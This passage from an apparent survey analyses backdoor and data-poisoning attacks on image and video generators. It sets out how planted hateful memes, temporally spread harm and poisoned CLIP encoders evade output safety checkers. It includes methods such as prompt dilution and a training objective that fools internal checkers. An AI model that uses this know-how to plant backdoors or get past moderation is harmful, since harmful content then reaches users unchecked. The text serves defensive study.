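There may be no single right answer to whether a checker should block Pepe the Frog, whereas nearly everyone would agree that a violence checker made an error if it passed a photograph of a stabbing. Wu and colleagues describe the harm separately for different groups. Members of the community that a meme attacks may find it disturbing, and the owner of the service may lose users' trust. Other people may see nothing wrong with the picture until they learn what it means.

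In a talk about the study, Wu and colleagues give the example of a Jewish user who asks for "a photo of a kippah", the traditional head covering, and receives an antisemitic caricature. The request makes the insult worse, because the picture seems to be the service's answer to a question about the user's own religion. A historian who asks for the same caricature to illustrate a lecture on propaganda may not be harmed by it at all. The checker receives an identical image in both cases. (The researchers deliberately left such pairings of meme and community out of their experiments so that nobody could copy them.)

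Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this problem. Developers train a classifier on images that people have labelled safe or unsafe. If the labellers don't know a symbol, they will probably call it safe, and the classifier will learn to pass it. If the same people label the test images, passing the symbol counts as correct, so the classifier could have perfect accuracy and still let through every picture that uses the symbol to insult someone.

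Better training data can't fix this until somebody decides that the symbol belongs in an unsafe category. That decision is easy with Happy Merchant for anyone who recognises it, but harder with Pepe, because blocking every picture would protect some users and annoy others who meant nothing hateful by it. A vision-language model with a written policy could apply the decision without retraining, but somebody would still have to write the decision into the policy.

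### The defences Wu and colleagues propose

Wu and colleagues made the attack public partly to help service owners defend against it. They propose that owners check finished images specifically for hateful memes. An owner could use a vision-language model to compare each image's embedding with those of known memes, and could also train a classifier to recognise existing memes. Both methods would need regular updates as new memes appear. Wu and colleagues also recommend collecting reports from users and fine-tuning the generator to produce clean images for any prompt that has produced unsafe ones. They write that these measures mean the risks "can be effectively mitigated".

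They don't test any of this, and the one defence they tried, fine-tuning on an unrelated prompt, failed. Their similarity scores give a rough idea of how well the comparison with known memes might work if the owner stores a BLIP embedding of each original meme. After poisoning with 20 images, the cat pictures averaged 82% similarity for Happy Merchant, so a check that blocks any image above 70% would probably catch most of them. The average for Pepe was 66%, so a good many would pass.

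Lowering the threshold to 60% would catch more pictures of Pepe but might also block a lot of harmless images, because the clean model's cats and trucks are already about 60% similar to each other. The owner would need a separate threshold for each meme and would have to test it on harmless cartoons as well as photographs. Ordinary cartoon frogs could be especially hard to distinguish from Pepe. The attackers needed only five images when they captioned Pepe as a cartoon frog, probably because the clean model's cartoon frogs already looked a lot like him.

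A trained classifier might separate the two more reliably. The owner could collect examples as the attackers did, by searching 4chan for variants of each meme, and add ordinary cartoons as safe examples. The proposal therefore seems workable for well-known memes, although this study does not show how many images would still get through.

New memes are harder to catch because a checker can't compare an image with a meme that isn't on its list yet. Wu and colleagues mention the inverted red triangle, which has recently acquired a hateful use, and they believe their attack would work with such symbols too. Even after the triangle is added to the list, a similarity check could confuse such a simple shape with a road sign.

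The delay before an update can matter more than the quality of the updated checker. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 requests a day trigger the attack and 80% of them produce a new meme that the checker always passes. If the owner takes ten days to notice and update the checker, users will see 800 hateful images. If the updated checker catches 90% of them, users will see eight a day, and it will take 100 days for another 800 to get through.

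User reports could shorten the delay. They suit this kind of harm because members of the targeted community are the most likely to recognise the symbol. But someone has to see the image before reporting it, and many people will close the page without reporting anything. If the owner waits for several reports before acting, several more people will be harmed.

Once someone reports the prompt, fine-tuning on clean pictures may repair the generator. The dog experiment is encouraging because one ordinary photograph restored most of the dog pictures. However, the attackers had never captioned a meme as a dog, and they added the photograph during the poisoning rather than afterward. Removing a link the model has already learned from 20 examples could take more than one picture of a cat.

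A service could also check whether each finished image shows what the user requested, and hold back those that don't. This would need no list of memes, so it might catch even a brand-new one. Wu and colleagues used BLIP to measure whether the poisoned models' images still looked like cats, and found that fewer did as the number of poisoned images grew, but they used the result only to measure the strength of the attack. The check would work less well when the image combines a cat with parts of the meme. It would probably also fail if the model produced Pepe in reply to "a photo of a cartoon frog", because Pepe is a cartoon frog and so matches the request.

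### The same attack with sexual images

Wu and colleagues also used the stealthier attack to make "a photo of a cat" produce pictures of naked women, while requests for dogs still produced dogs. They show a random selection of the results but report no success rate, and again they didn't run a checker. The developers of Stable Diffusion v2 had filtered its training images with LAION's NSFW detector, but 20 new images undid the benefit for this prompt.

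An output checker has a much better chance against this variant than against the memes. The Stable Diffusion checker and NudeNet both target sexual content, and a user who asked for a cat can tell without any background knowledge that a picture of a naked woman is wrong. The checker could still miss many of the images, as Stable Diffusion's did in *Adversarial Nibbler*, but an operator can measure the miss rate on labelled images and add a second detector if it is too high. The operator can't do this for a meme they have never heard of, because they have no labelled images of it.

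## A video generator backdoored so that single frames look harmless

The harm in a video may not be visible in any single frame. In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the first backdoor attack on a text-to-video generator. They designed its output to get past moderation that inspects one frame at a time. This is checker-aware poisoning, because they chose the planted content with the expected checker in mind. Lapid and Dubin made no such attempt to avoid detection with their poisoned ControlNet.

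### Harm spread over time

In Wang and colleagues' scenario, someone downloads a video generator, pays an outside firm to fine-tune it, measures the quality of its videos and puts it online. A prompt containing the trigger then produces a clip that mostly shows what the user asked for, but with harmful content in details the prompt left open, such as the background. Wang and colleagues planted three kinds of target: an offensive message that viewers piece together over the clip, a background object that turns into an insult, and a scene whose mood becomes disturbing.

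A video is a series of still images, so a service can reuse an image checker by running it on some of the frames. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's video generator Sora checked one frame per second. The trade publication SecurityBrief Asia reports that Sora's guardrails check prompts, generated frames and audio transcripts.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, prove that such a checker has a limit no threshold can fix. Suppose it gives each frame f a score s(f), and the clip has T frames. The score for the whole clip is

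clip score = max( s(f₁), s(f₂), …, s(f_T) )

and the checker blocks the clip if this is above the threshold. Shuffling the frames doesn't change the largest score. If a clip is harmful only in its original order, a checker that passes the harmless shuffled version must therefore pass the harmful one too. The same holds for a video checker that averages its frames' embeddings before judging them.

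The proof doesn't cover every clip in *BadVideo*. Some might still be offensive with their frames shuffled, and a checker that looked at several frames together could catch those without knowing the order.

Cao and colleagues tested whether people see this kind of harm by showing 110 participants 61 clips from unpoisoned generators, along with harmless clips for comparison. Participants would have blocked 70.6% of the clips when the frames were in their original order, 16.0% when the frames were shuffled and 9.8% when they saw only one frame. They would have blocked about 5% of the harmless clips.

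Checking more frames helps somewhat. Of 107 harmful clips that passed a checker sampling eight of their 97 frames, 35 contained an unsafe frame that the checker had skipped. The other 72 passed even when every frame was checked.

### How often the attack works

Wang and colleagues attacked two open generators, LaVie and Open-Sora. Volunteers watched a random sample of 100 backdoored videos and judged whether each contained the target. A multimodal model checked a larger set for the target, using all the frames of each video.

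| Generator | Target | Success rate, volunteers | Success rate, multimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | Message in parts | 92.3% | 84.3% |
| LaVie | Changing object | 91.6% | 86.5% |
| LaVie | Changing mood | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| Open-Sora | Message in parts | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Open-Sora | Changing object | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| Open-Sora | Changing mood | 93.5% | 96.4% |

These figures estimate the emission rate better than Lapid and Dubin's do, because they include clips whether or not a safety classifier flagged them. Neither the volunteers nor the model found the targets in clips from the unpoisoned generators. The success rate stayed above 80% after further fine-tuning on clean videos, so an owner can't rely on ordinary customisation to remove the backdoor.

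Comparing the output with the prompt works badly against this backdoor, though it might catch one that replaces a cat with a new meme. A multimodal model judged that 73–76% of LaVie's backdoored clips still showed what the prompt described, compared with 78.5% of clips from a version fine-tuned without poisoned data. Wang and colleagues also asked a model to look for anything in the frames that the prompt hadn't mentioned. It flagged 9 of 50 backdoored videos and 11 of 50 clean ones. Such additions don't indicate tampering because almost every video contains things its prompt didn't mention.

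### What the moderation systems found

Wang and colleagues then tested four models as checkers: two general ones (OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and two built for moderation (OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard 3 Vision). In one version of the test, the instructions included a warning that harmful content might unfold over time or across several frames. The table gives the detection rates.

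| Checker | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0% | 0% |

They attribute the two zeros to the moderation models' lists of hazards, which don't include harm that develops over time. Missing categories could also be part of the reason. OpenAI's model doesn't check images for hate or harassment, so it might have passed an insult even if one frame had shown all of it. A control clip with the whole insult in one frame would separate the two explanations.

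GPT-4o's results also depended heavily on how much of the video it received:

| Frames shown | Detection rate | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 12% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 5.0 |
| 8 | 25% | 7.1 |
| 16 | 52% | 12.6 |

As a rough illustration, if 90% of 1,000 triggered requests produce harmful videos, a check that detects 2% of them lets 882 of the 900 reach a viewer, and a check that detects 52% lets 432 through. The second check takes four and a half times as long and still misses nearly half of the harmful videos. Wang and colleagues give no false positive rate, so it may also block many harmless videos.

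The multimodal judge that measured the attack's success did much better. Given the whole video, it found the planted content in at least 80% of the clips for every target, which shows that single-frame moderation fails partly because the checker receives only single frames. However, the judge was given the attacker's target and only had to confirm that it was there, whereas a safety checker has to detect harm without a description of it. The 12% and 52% are closer to what an operator could expect before discovering the attack.

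*Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* describes a similar difficulty with still images. The images match their prompts despite the bias, which is hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know about it in advance.

### Checkers that watch the whole video

Models newer than GPT-4o have the same weakness. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, tested more than 30 multimodal models on videos whose separate parts are harmless. The videos didn't come from poisoned generators. People judged 96% of the harmful videos to be harmful when they saw them whole, but only 2.5% when they saw the scenes separately and out of order.

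Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 17.9% of the harmful videos without sound, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 20.7% and GPT-5.4 detected 11.2%. When the instructions included a list of unsafe categories with definitions, the rates rose to 44.3%, 38.3% and 14.5%. A detection counted only if the model also explained the harm correctly, so a service that blocks on the verdict alone might stop somewhat more. These models passed at least 97% of the harmless videos, and a stricter setting might catch more harmful videos but also flag more harmless ones.

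Giving the models, including GPT-4o, more than eight frames changed the results by at most 1.7 percentage points. In *BadVideo*, however, GPT-4o's detection rate doubled between eight and 16 frames. The difference may come from the videos. A checker needs enough frames to catch harm that appears briefly, but if the harm depends on how one scene relates to the next, the checker may miss the connection even with all the relevant frames.

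A checker also has to use the order of the frames. X-CLIP, an encoder that compares a video with a text, is meant to represent whole clips, but its average similarity score barely changed, from 0.2429 to 0.2430, when Cao and colleagues shuffled the frames of 168 real videos of people in action. They also tested a multimodal model that processes frames in order. It scored harmful clips above their shuffled versions 74% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 84% for the human ratings. They acknowledge that this test is partly circular, because the same model had helped to select the harmful clips.

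Speed is another obstacle. *SafeLens* (2026) describes existing whole-video guardrail models as strong but relatively slow, partly because they spend the same amount of computation on every video. It proposes screening videos first with lightweight components, which could make sense for a service where nearly all videos are harmless. But if this screening misses harm that only shows across several frames, the slower model may never check the video.

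### The advantage of testing in advance

An attacker can consult a public checker as often as they like before releasing a poisoned model. Suppose it blocks 95% of the harmful images that an attacker might plant, and the attacker tries n unrelated candidates. The chance that at least one passes is

P(at least one passes) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that at least one image passes the checker is 64% for 20 candidates and 99.4% for 100. The attacker plants one that passed, so the checker's 95% detection rate is a poor predictor of how well it will contain this attack. The checker may catch some of the variations that the generator produces on the chosen image, but the attacker can test those too.

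The attacker can also choose the kind of harm. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky prompts, measured how much harmful output from an unpoisoned Stable Diffusion still got through with a checker running. Its two checkers were a classifier for sexual images and Q16. The last column below gives the calculated range for how much could get past both, assuming the two tests counted the same images. The upper limit is the smaller of the two rates, and the lower limit is their sum minus 100%, or zero if that is negative.

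| Content | Past the sexual-image classifier | Past Q16 | Past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual images | 14% | 72% | 0–14% |
| Blood | 74% | 8% | 0–8% |
| Weapons | 84% | 30% | 14–30% |
| Theft | 82% | 82% | 64–82% |
| Political figures | 90% | 82% | 72–82% |

Together, the two checkers would stop most sexual images and most images of blood. They would do little to stop an attacker who wanted to embarrass a service with pictures of political figures. Even the seven proprietary classifiers that Quaye and colleagues tested flagged only three of the ten images that raters marked as hateful, though the sample was tiny.

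### Private, varied and updated checkers

Keeping the checker private removes much of this advantage. If an attacker can't test candidates, the planted image is more like a random draw, and a checker with a 95% detection rate has a good chance of blocking it. This works only if attackers can't access the checker at all. The developers of Stable Diffusion hid the list of concepts in a file that anyone could download, and Rando and colleagues recovered it. *Mirage* (2026) reports that attacks can also succeed against checkers that reveal only whether they accepted an image.

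*BadVideo* shows another limit of keeping a checker secret. Its attack exploited the general practice of inspecting frames one by one, which companies and researchers had described openly, and did not depend on any particular service's thresholds. A private checker that inspected frames the same way would have had the same weakness.

People who rely on a private checker can't see its gaps, which was also Rando and colleagues' objection to the hidden list. An operator could partly meet it by publishing which kinds of content the checker covers and how well it does on each, while keeping its weights and thresholds private. This would still tell attackers which categories are weak, but operators who rent the checker need that information too.

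Using different kinds of checkers makes the attacker's search harder, since the planted content has to pass all of them. How much a second checker helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Cao and colleagues found that when videos evaded a detector that examines frames in order, the harm tended to reappear in individual frames, where a single-frame checker could find it. Using both checkers held the attacker's success rate to about 30%, while the order-aware detector alone did hardly better than chance against such content.

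Updating the checker may be the defender's best response. The operator can change the checker at any time, but the attacker can't change what was planted in a released model unless the operator installs a new version from the same source. *Distributed Implicit Harm* gives some idea of how much an update can help, since training on examples of harm spread over time, with explanations, raised the strongest models' detection rates by more than 60 percentage points without increasing false positives. The training and test videos came from the same synthetic process, which probably helped, but detection also rose sharply on real videos from social media.

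The update can be much simpler once somebody has identified the planted content, because the operator can then check for it specifically. In *BadVideo*, a multimodal judge prompted to look for the planted content found it in 80.5–96.4% of backdoored clips and in none from the unpoisoned generators. An operator who had kept past videos could also run the new check on them to learn how many users had received the content. Neither step helps the people who saw it before the discovery, and viewers may take longer to report harmful content conveyed through a changing background than an obvious caricature.

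### Few poisoning studies run a checker

Researchers who poison still-image generators rarely test whether a safety checker would block the results. Duan and colleagues did, and their planted images of blood mostly got past the Stable Diffusion checker but not Q16, though they weren't trying to evade either one.

Researchers more often test whether someone could detect the attack at another stage. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which poisons a model to add a logo without any trigger, asked people and GPT-4o to examine the doctored training images, and both detected few of them. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* compares its method with four other backdoor defences, but with no ordinary output checker. Such comparisons help someone who suspects a backdoor, but they don't measure how much protection an operator's existing checker provides.

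For still images, these studies don show how often a generator's own versions of a planted image would pass a checker that had passed the original, which is the most important number for checker-aware poisoning. They also don't show how well a planted image chosen to pass one checker would do against a different one. An operator would need to know that before paying for a second checker.

Attacks on video are spreading to new kinds of generator. *BadAction* (2026) puts the trigger in the controls of an interactive video generator, which a user operates to steer the scene as it unfolds. Backdoor defences that inspect text or images don't examine those controls. An output checker could still catch the resulting video, but it would have to judge the scene while it is being generated, from less footage than the 16 frames GPT-4o had.

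## Stable Diffusion's shared CLIP model: when generator and checker fail together

A generator and its checker can fail from the same cause if they share a component, training data or a design assumption. The first version of Stable Diffusion seems a likely case because its generator and checker both contain part of CLIP.

### What the two parts have in common

In Stable Diffusion v1, CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding for the generator, and CLIP's image encoder turns the finished image into an embedding for the checker. Both encoders appear to come from the same version of CLIP, ViT-L/14. The text encoder also produced the embeddings of the checker's stored concepts, but Rando and colleagues found that these are fixed, so the checker doesn't run the text encoder when it judges an image.

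In version 2, the overlap is between the training-data filter and the safety checker. The model's text encoder comes from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, but its developers filtered the training images with LAION's NSFW detector. That detector is also based on CLIP, as the name of its repository, "CLIP-based-NSFW-Detector", indicates. The same repository contains the plain-text list of the v1 checker's concepts, so the filter and the checker probably share a definition of unsafe content as well as a type of encoder.

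Two models can share a weights file, so an attacker who alters it compromises both. They can have separate weights but share training data, and so learn the same wrong associations. Or they can make similar errors even if they have nothing in common, because some images are hard for any model.

CLIP's text and image encoders have separate weights, but OpenAI trained them together on the same images and captions. If a hateful symbol never appeared in that data, the text encoder won't have learned its name, and the image encoder won't have learned to link it to its meaning. This shared gap is fairly harmless until someone fine-tunes the generator on pictures of the symbol. The generator can then draw it, but the checker is no better at recognizing it.

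With version 2, the risk is greatest if an operator reuses LAION's detector as the output checker. Any sexual images that the detector missed stayed in the training data, so the generator may have learned to draw similar ones, which the detector would also tend to pass. This matters only if the attacker plants images before the screening.

### A backdoor in the text encoder

Struppek and colleagues, who used a Cyrillic "o" to trigger pictures of Rick Astley, altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, so the checker's image encoder and stored embeddings were unchanged. This doesn't establish that the checker can still recognise the planted content, but two of their tests help show whether it can.

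In one test, they put a trigger into each of 100 ordinary captions, generated the images and used a clean CLIP model to compare them with the attacker's hidden prompt. The hidden prompts in their experiments included "A large knife" and "A soldier fighting in war". As a baseline, they gave the same prompts openly to the clean generator, and its images matched them with an average similarity of 0.30. They conclude that the triggers reliably produced the hidden content, even in an encoder with 32 backdoors. A clean CLIP model can therefore recognise what a poisoned CLIP text encoder made the generator draw.

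The Stable Diffusion checker makes the same kind of comparison with its own list of concepts. If the hidden prompt describes a naked person, the checker should be about as likely to catch the image as it would be with an unpoisoned generator. If the prompt describes a soldier, the image will pass, but only because the list has no concept for war.

The other test paired poisoned text encoders with the clean image encoder to sort photographs from ImageNet-V2 into categories. CLIP does this by comparing each photograph's embedding with the embeddings of the category names. The clean pair got 69.82% right, and accuracy fell only slightly when the text encoder contained many backdoors. So if an operator adds a concept such as "blood" to the checker and computes its embedding with the text encoder already in the pipeline, the embedding will probably be about right even if that encoder is poisoned.

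An attacker could prevent this, though. Struppek and colleagues also used their method to train an encoder to treat words related to nudity as an empty string. The attacker could do the same to "blood" and add a trigger that still produces bloody pictures. The operator's new concept would then be the embedding of an empty phrase, and the check would fail without an error message. Computing the embedding with a fresh copy of CLIP from OpenAI avoids the problem.

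Sharing a compromised file is a danger in other systems too. Struppek and colleagues put a text encoder with 32 backdoors into CLIP Retrieval, an image search tool, without further modification. They ran one query 32 times, changing only the trigger character, and the tool returned images close to the attacker's targets.

A backdoor in CLIP's image encoder would be much worse for the checker. An attacker could train the encoder to give a harmless embedding to any picture with a small mark in one corner, then train the generator to add that mark to its harmful images. Struppek and colleagues cite earlier work in which Carlini and Terzis planted backdoors in CLIP's image encoder, but that attack required training CLIP from scratch, which takes hundreds of GPU hours per model. Fine-tuning an existing encoder might be much faster, judging by the 100 seconds that the text-encoder attack took.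 The operator would have to install both the attacker's image encoder and the attacker's generator, which could easily happen if they came in one download.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers studied joint failures long before image checkers existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's answer. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail on the same run once in a million. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

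Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

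The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But they failed together far more often than expected by chance. The expected numbers in the table follow from the programs' individual failure rates.

| Programs failing on the same case | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | about 126 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | less than 1 | 704 |

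Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Many joint failures involved programs from both universities, so shared teachers don't explain those failures. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. About half of the faults in the experiment affected two or more programs.

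Some critics objected that the programmers were students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson later accused some of the critics of making inaccurate statements about their work. Bishop (1995) raises a more interesting objection in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, a survey of the field. The specification contains many "or" conditions, and a wrong intermediate result has no effect on an "or" unless all its other inputs are false. Unrelated errors can therefore stay hidden most of the time and then appear on the same inputs. Bishop suggests that this may make the missile task something of a worst case.

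He also describes a follow-up to an experiment with programs for protecting nuclear reactors. Some pairs of faults in those programs caused joint failures far more often than independence predicts, and others far less often. In the latter cases, one program's only possible error was to output a 1 and the other's was to output a 0, so they could never both be wrong on the same input. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other applications, and an image checker is a very different application. Still, their experiment is a good reason not to assume that the two layers fail independently just because different people built them.

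### Why hard cases raise the joint failure rate

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if the programmers never communicate. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two separately written programs then both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the system receives, the joint failure rate is

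average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

If the programs failed independently, the squared average would be the probability that they fail together. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult, so when some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

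A generator's safeguards and its output checker are usually different kinds of systems, so they need a more general formula. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If a(x) and b(x) are the two layers' failure probabilities on input x, the formula becomes

joint failure rate = average of a(x) × average of b(x) + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

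The covariance is positive if the layers tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if each tends to work where the other fails. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that a negative covariance makes the system more reliable than it would be if the layers failed independently, but describes this as unlikely.

In an invented example, a developer uses two layers of defence: screening the training images, and an output checker that later inspects the generated images. Of the harmful images an attacker might use, 90% are easy to recognise, and each layer misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard to recognise, and each layer misses half of them. Within each group, the layers' errors are independent.

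| Images | Share of total | Each layer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

Both layers miss 251 of 10,000 images, nearly all of them from the hard group. That is about seven times the 35 images, or 0.35%, that an operator would expect from multiplying the two miss rates, knowing only that each layer misses 5.9%.

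Now suppose that the second layer has different weaknesses. It still misses half of the images in one tenth of the total, but these are images that the first layer finds easy. Each layer's average is still 5.9%. Both now miss only

0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 2 × (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.108%

That is 11 images in 10,000. The two versions of the second layer would perform equally well when tested alone, yet one combination lets through 23 times as many images as the other. Operators can find the difference only by running both layers on the same images and counting how many get past both.

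### An attacker who uses only the hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. This is reasonable for radar echoes, but an attacker can choose every harmful image from the hard group, and in the example above both layers would then miss 25% of them. That is ten times the average joint rate and 72 times what independence predicts. If the layers have different weaknesses, however, the worst the attacker can do by choosing a group is

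0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%

The advantage of different weaknesses grows from a factor of 23 to a factor of 50 once an attacker is choosing the images. (An attacker who can test individual images on both layers does better still, by planting one that passed.)

The two layers fail independently in the attack with a 25% joint miss rate, because all the images come from one group, so their difficulty doesn't vary and the covariance is zero. Independent failures are therefore not enough to protect an operator.

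Rando and colleagues got explicit images past the Stable Diffusion checker by adding unrelated details to the prompt, a method they call "prompt dilution". A prompt for a naked man usually triggers the checker, but when they asked for a billboard above a street, with a naked man in an explicit pose on it, the images evaded the checker about half the time. The checker summarises the whole picture in one CLIP embedding, and the street, the sky and the billboard move that embedding away from "nude".

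An attacker could plant such diluted pictures deliberately. Q16, MHSC and LAION's detector also judge a picture from a CLIP embedding, so they may have the same weakness. However, training on labelled images could have made them give more weight to small explicit details. NudeNet's detector looks for individual body parts, so it should be less sensitive to the surroundings and would probably complement the Stable Diffusion checker better than another CLIP-based classifier, at least for sexual images. Rando and colleagues suggest dividing a picture into its components and checking each one, which would keep CLIP but remove much of the dilution.

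### Checkers that read the generator's internal states

Some newer designs connect the checker to the generator much more closely. *InGuard* (2026), for example, describes checks built into the generator. Such checks can use the generator's intermediate results, such as the text embedding or the partly denoised image. They may be able to stop an unsafe image early, which would save time. But if the generator is poisoned, the attacker controls the system that produces the checker's inputs.

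How much this matters depends on where the attacker intervened. In Struppek and colleagues' attack, the poisoned text encoder gives a prompt containing the trigger almost the same embedding as the attacker's hidden prompt. A checker that reads this embedding would therefore receive a description of the planted content, whereas an ordinary prompt filter receives only the text about boats on a lake. Struppek and colleagues consider detection based on a model's internal activations a promising defence, but they leave its development to others.

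The same checker would probably fail against an attack that changes only the denoising network. If such an attack turns "a photo of a cat" into a hateful meme, the text embedding still describes a cat. A checker could read the denoising network's states instead, but fine-tuning changes the network that produces them. States that represented "cat" in the clean model might represent something else in the poisoned one, and a checker trained on the clean model might not detect the attack.

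An attacker who has a copy of the checker could also train the generator to deceive it, by adding a term to Struppek and colleagues' training objective:

loss = utility loss + β × backdoor loss + γ × internal checker's score

The last term is the checker's average harm score on prompts with the trigger, so training would push the model toward internal states that look safe but still lead to the harmful picture. An attacker could try the same thing against an output checker, but then the picture itself has to pass, and altering it too much could remove the harm. Many different internal states may lead to nearly the same picture, which probably gives the attacker more freedom against an internal check. Experiments are needed to show whether this works in practice, and an operator who adopts an internal check would be wise to keep a separate check on the finished image.

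### Checkers trained on generated images

A poisoned generator can also affect a checker through the checker's training data. MHSC, for example, was trained on generated images. If the generator that made a checker's training images has a backdoor, the checker may learn one too.

Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, demonstrate this with ordinary object classifiers. Their attack, Eidolon, has these steps:

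1. The attackers design a small visual pattern that makes a clean CLIP model mistake other objects, such as dogs, for cats.
2. They fine-tune Stable Diffusion's denoising network on four or five pictures of each of these other objects with the pattern added.
3. They alter the text encoder, with a teacher and a student as in Struppek and colleagues' attack, so that a common misspelling such as "ct" for "cat" produces a picture of another object with the pattern.
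4. A developer uses the poisoned generator to make training images. When a prompt contains the misspelling, the generator draws a dog with the pattern, and the developer's dataset labels it "cat".
5. A classifier trained on this dataset learns that anything with the pattern is a cat.

The attackers don't need access to the classifier or its training. For one small classifier trained partly on 10,000 generated images, Al Nahian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 50% when the misspelling appeared in 0.5% of the prompts and 94% when it appeared in 2%. Because the developer had few real images, the generated ones also made classifiers more accurate on normal pictures, so the developer would have no obvious reason to suspect the generated images.

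Al Nahian and colleagues tested 12 classifier designs, none of them a safety checker, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which are image datasets of everyday objects. Two other papers describe the same route. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) reports high attack success rates against classifiers of objects and traffic signs. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) studies attackers who release a poisoned diffusion model so that its images will plant backdoors in other people's models.

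An attacker could use this attack on a safety checker to make the generator and checker fail together. Suppose a developer uses the poisoned generator to make training images for the checker, and labels them "safe" because their prompts are harmless. For some of those prompts, the generator produces violent images that contain the pattern, so the checker learns to treat the pattern as a sign of safety. Later, the generator adds the pattern to the violent images it shows users, and the checker passes them.

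If people look at the training images, this would be harder than making a classifier confuse cats with dogs, since anyone would notice a stabbing labelled "safe". Automatic label checks offer less protection. Al Nahian and colleagues used BLIP, the image-and-text model that also appears in the hateful-meme study, to check whether 180 pictures with the pattern showed the object on their label. BLIP wrongly matched 97.22% of the pictures to their labels. With an ordinary pattern that the attackers hadn't optimised, it did so for only 0.5%.

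A developer could try to clean each image before passing it to the trained classifier. In one test, this reduced the attack's success rate from 99.80% to 18.68%, but accuracy on normal images fell from 85.56% to 52.62%. A safety checker that lost that much accuracy would hardly be worth running. A better precaution seems to be training the classifier on images from several unrelated generators, with labels that don't come from the prompts.

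### Measured overlaps in errors

The BLIP result also shows that two vision models can share an error. The attackers optimised the pattern against a CLIP model, without using BLIP, and it still fooled BLIP. The choice of CLIP model mattered a good deal, since patterns optimised against the smaller ViT-B/32 passed BLIP's check only 34.80% of the time. An attacker who can't access an operator's private checker might therefore optimise patterns against a strong public model and hope they also fool the checker. Because these patterns were specially designed, the result doesn't measure how often the two models make the same mistakes on normal pictures.

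We can compare two real safety layers, the prompt check and the image check, using figures from OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0. The "if independent" column shows the product of their miss rates.

| Mode | Prompt check misses | Image check misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.8% | 12.7% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Thinking | 52.2% | 23.1% | about 12% | 12.5% |

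The measured rates are only slightly higher than independence predicts, and in thinking mode the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap is much smaller than the factor of seven in the invented example, perhaps because one check is applied to the request and the other to the picture. If the generator is poisoned, though, only the image check still offers protection.

Q16 and the Stable Diffusion checker both use CLIP's image encoder, but on Duan and colleagues' 159 bloody images, Q16 missed 10 and the Stable Diffusion checker missed 151. CLIP's embeddings evidently contained enough information to recognise the blood, so two checkers can share a type of encoder without making the same errors.

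The totals don't show how many images got past both checkers. The number must be between two and 10, and if the checkers' verdicts were independent, we would expect between nine and 10. The researchers would have to report both verdicts on each image for readers to find the exact number.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of sharing CLIP between a generator and its checker. An experiment could do so by planting the same content in two generators, one with a CLIP text encoder and one without. It would then run a CLIP-based checker and a different type of checker on both sets of images. If sharing CLIP matters, the CLIP-based checker should do worse on images from the generator that uses CLIP, while the other checker should not.

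## Open pipelines that run without a checker

Even a checker that shares no weakness with the generator can't contain it if the program never runs the checker. A company that hosts a generator decides for all its users whether to run one. With an open model, anyone can download the weights and build a pipeline with or without a checker. Many people who leave it out have good reasons, but they also lose protection against any poisoning they don't know about.

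### Which pipelines include one

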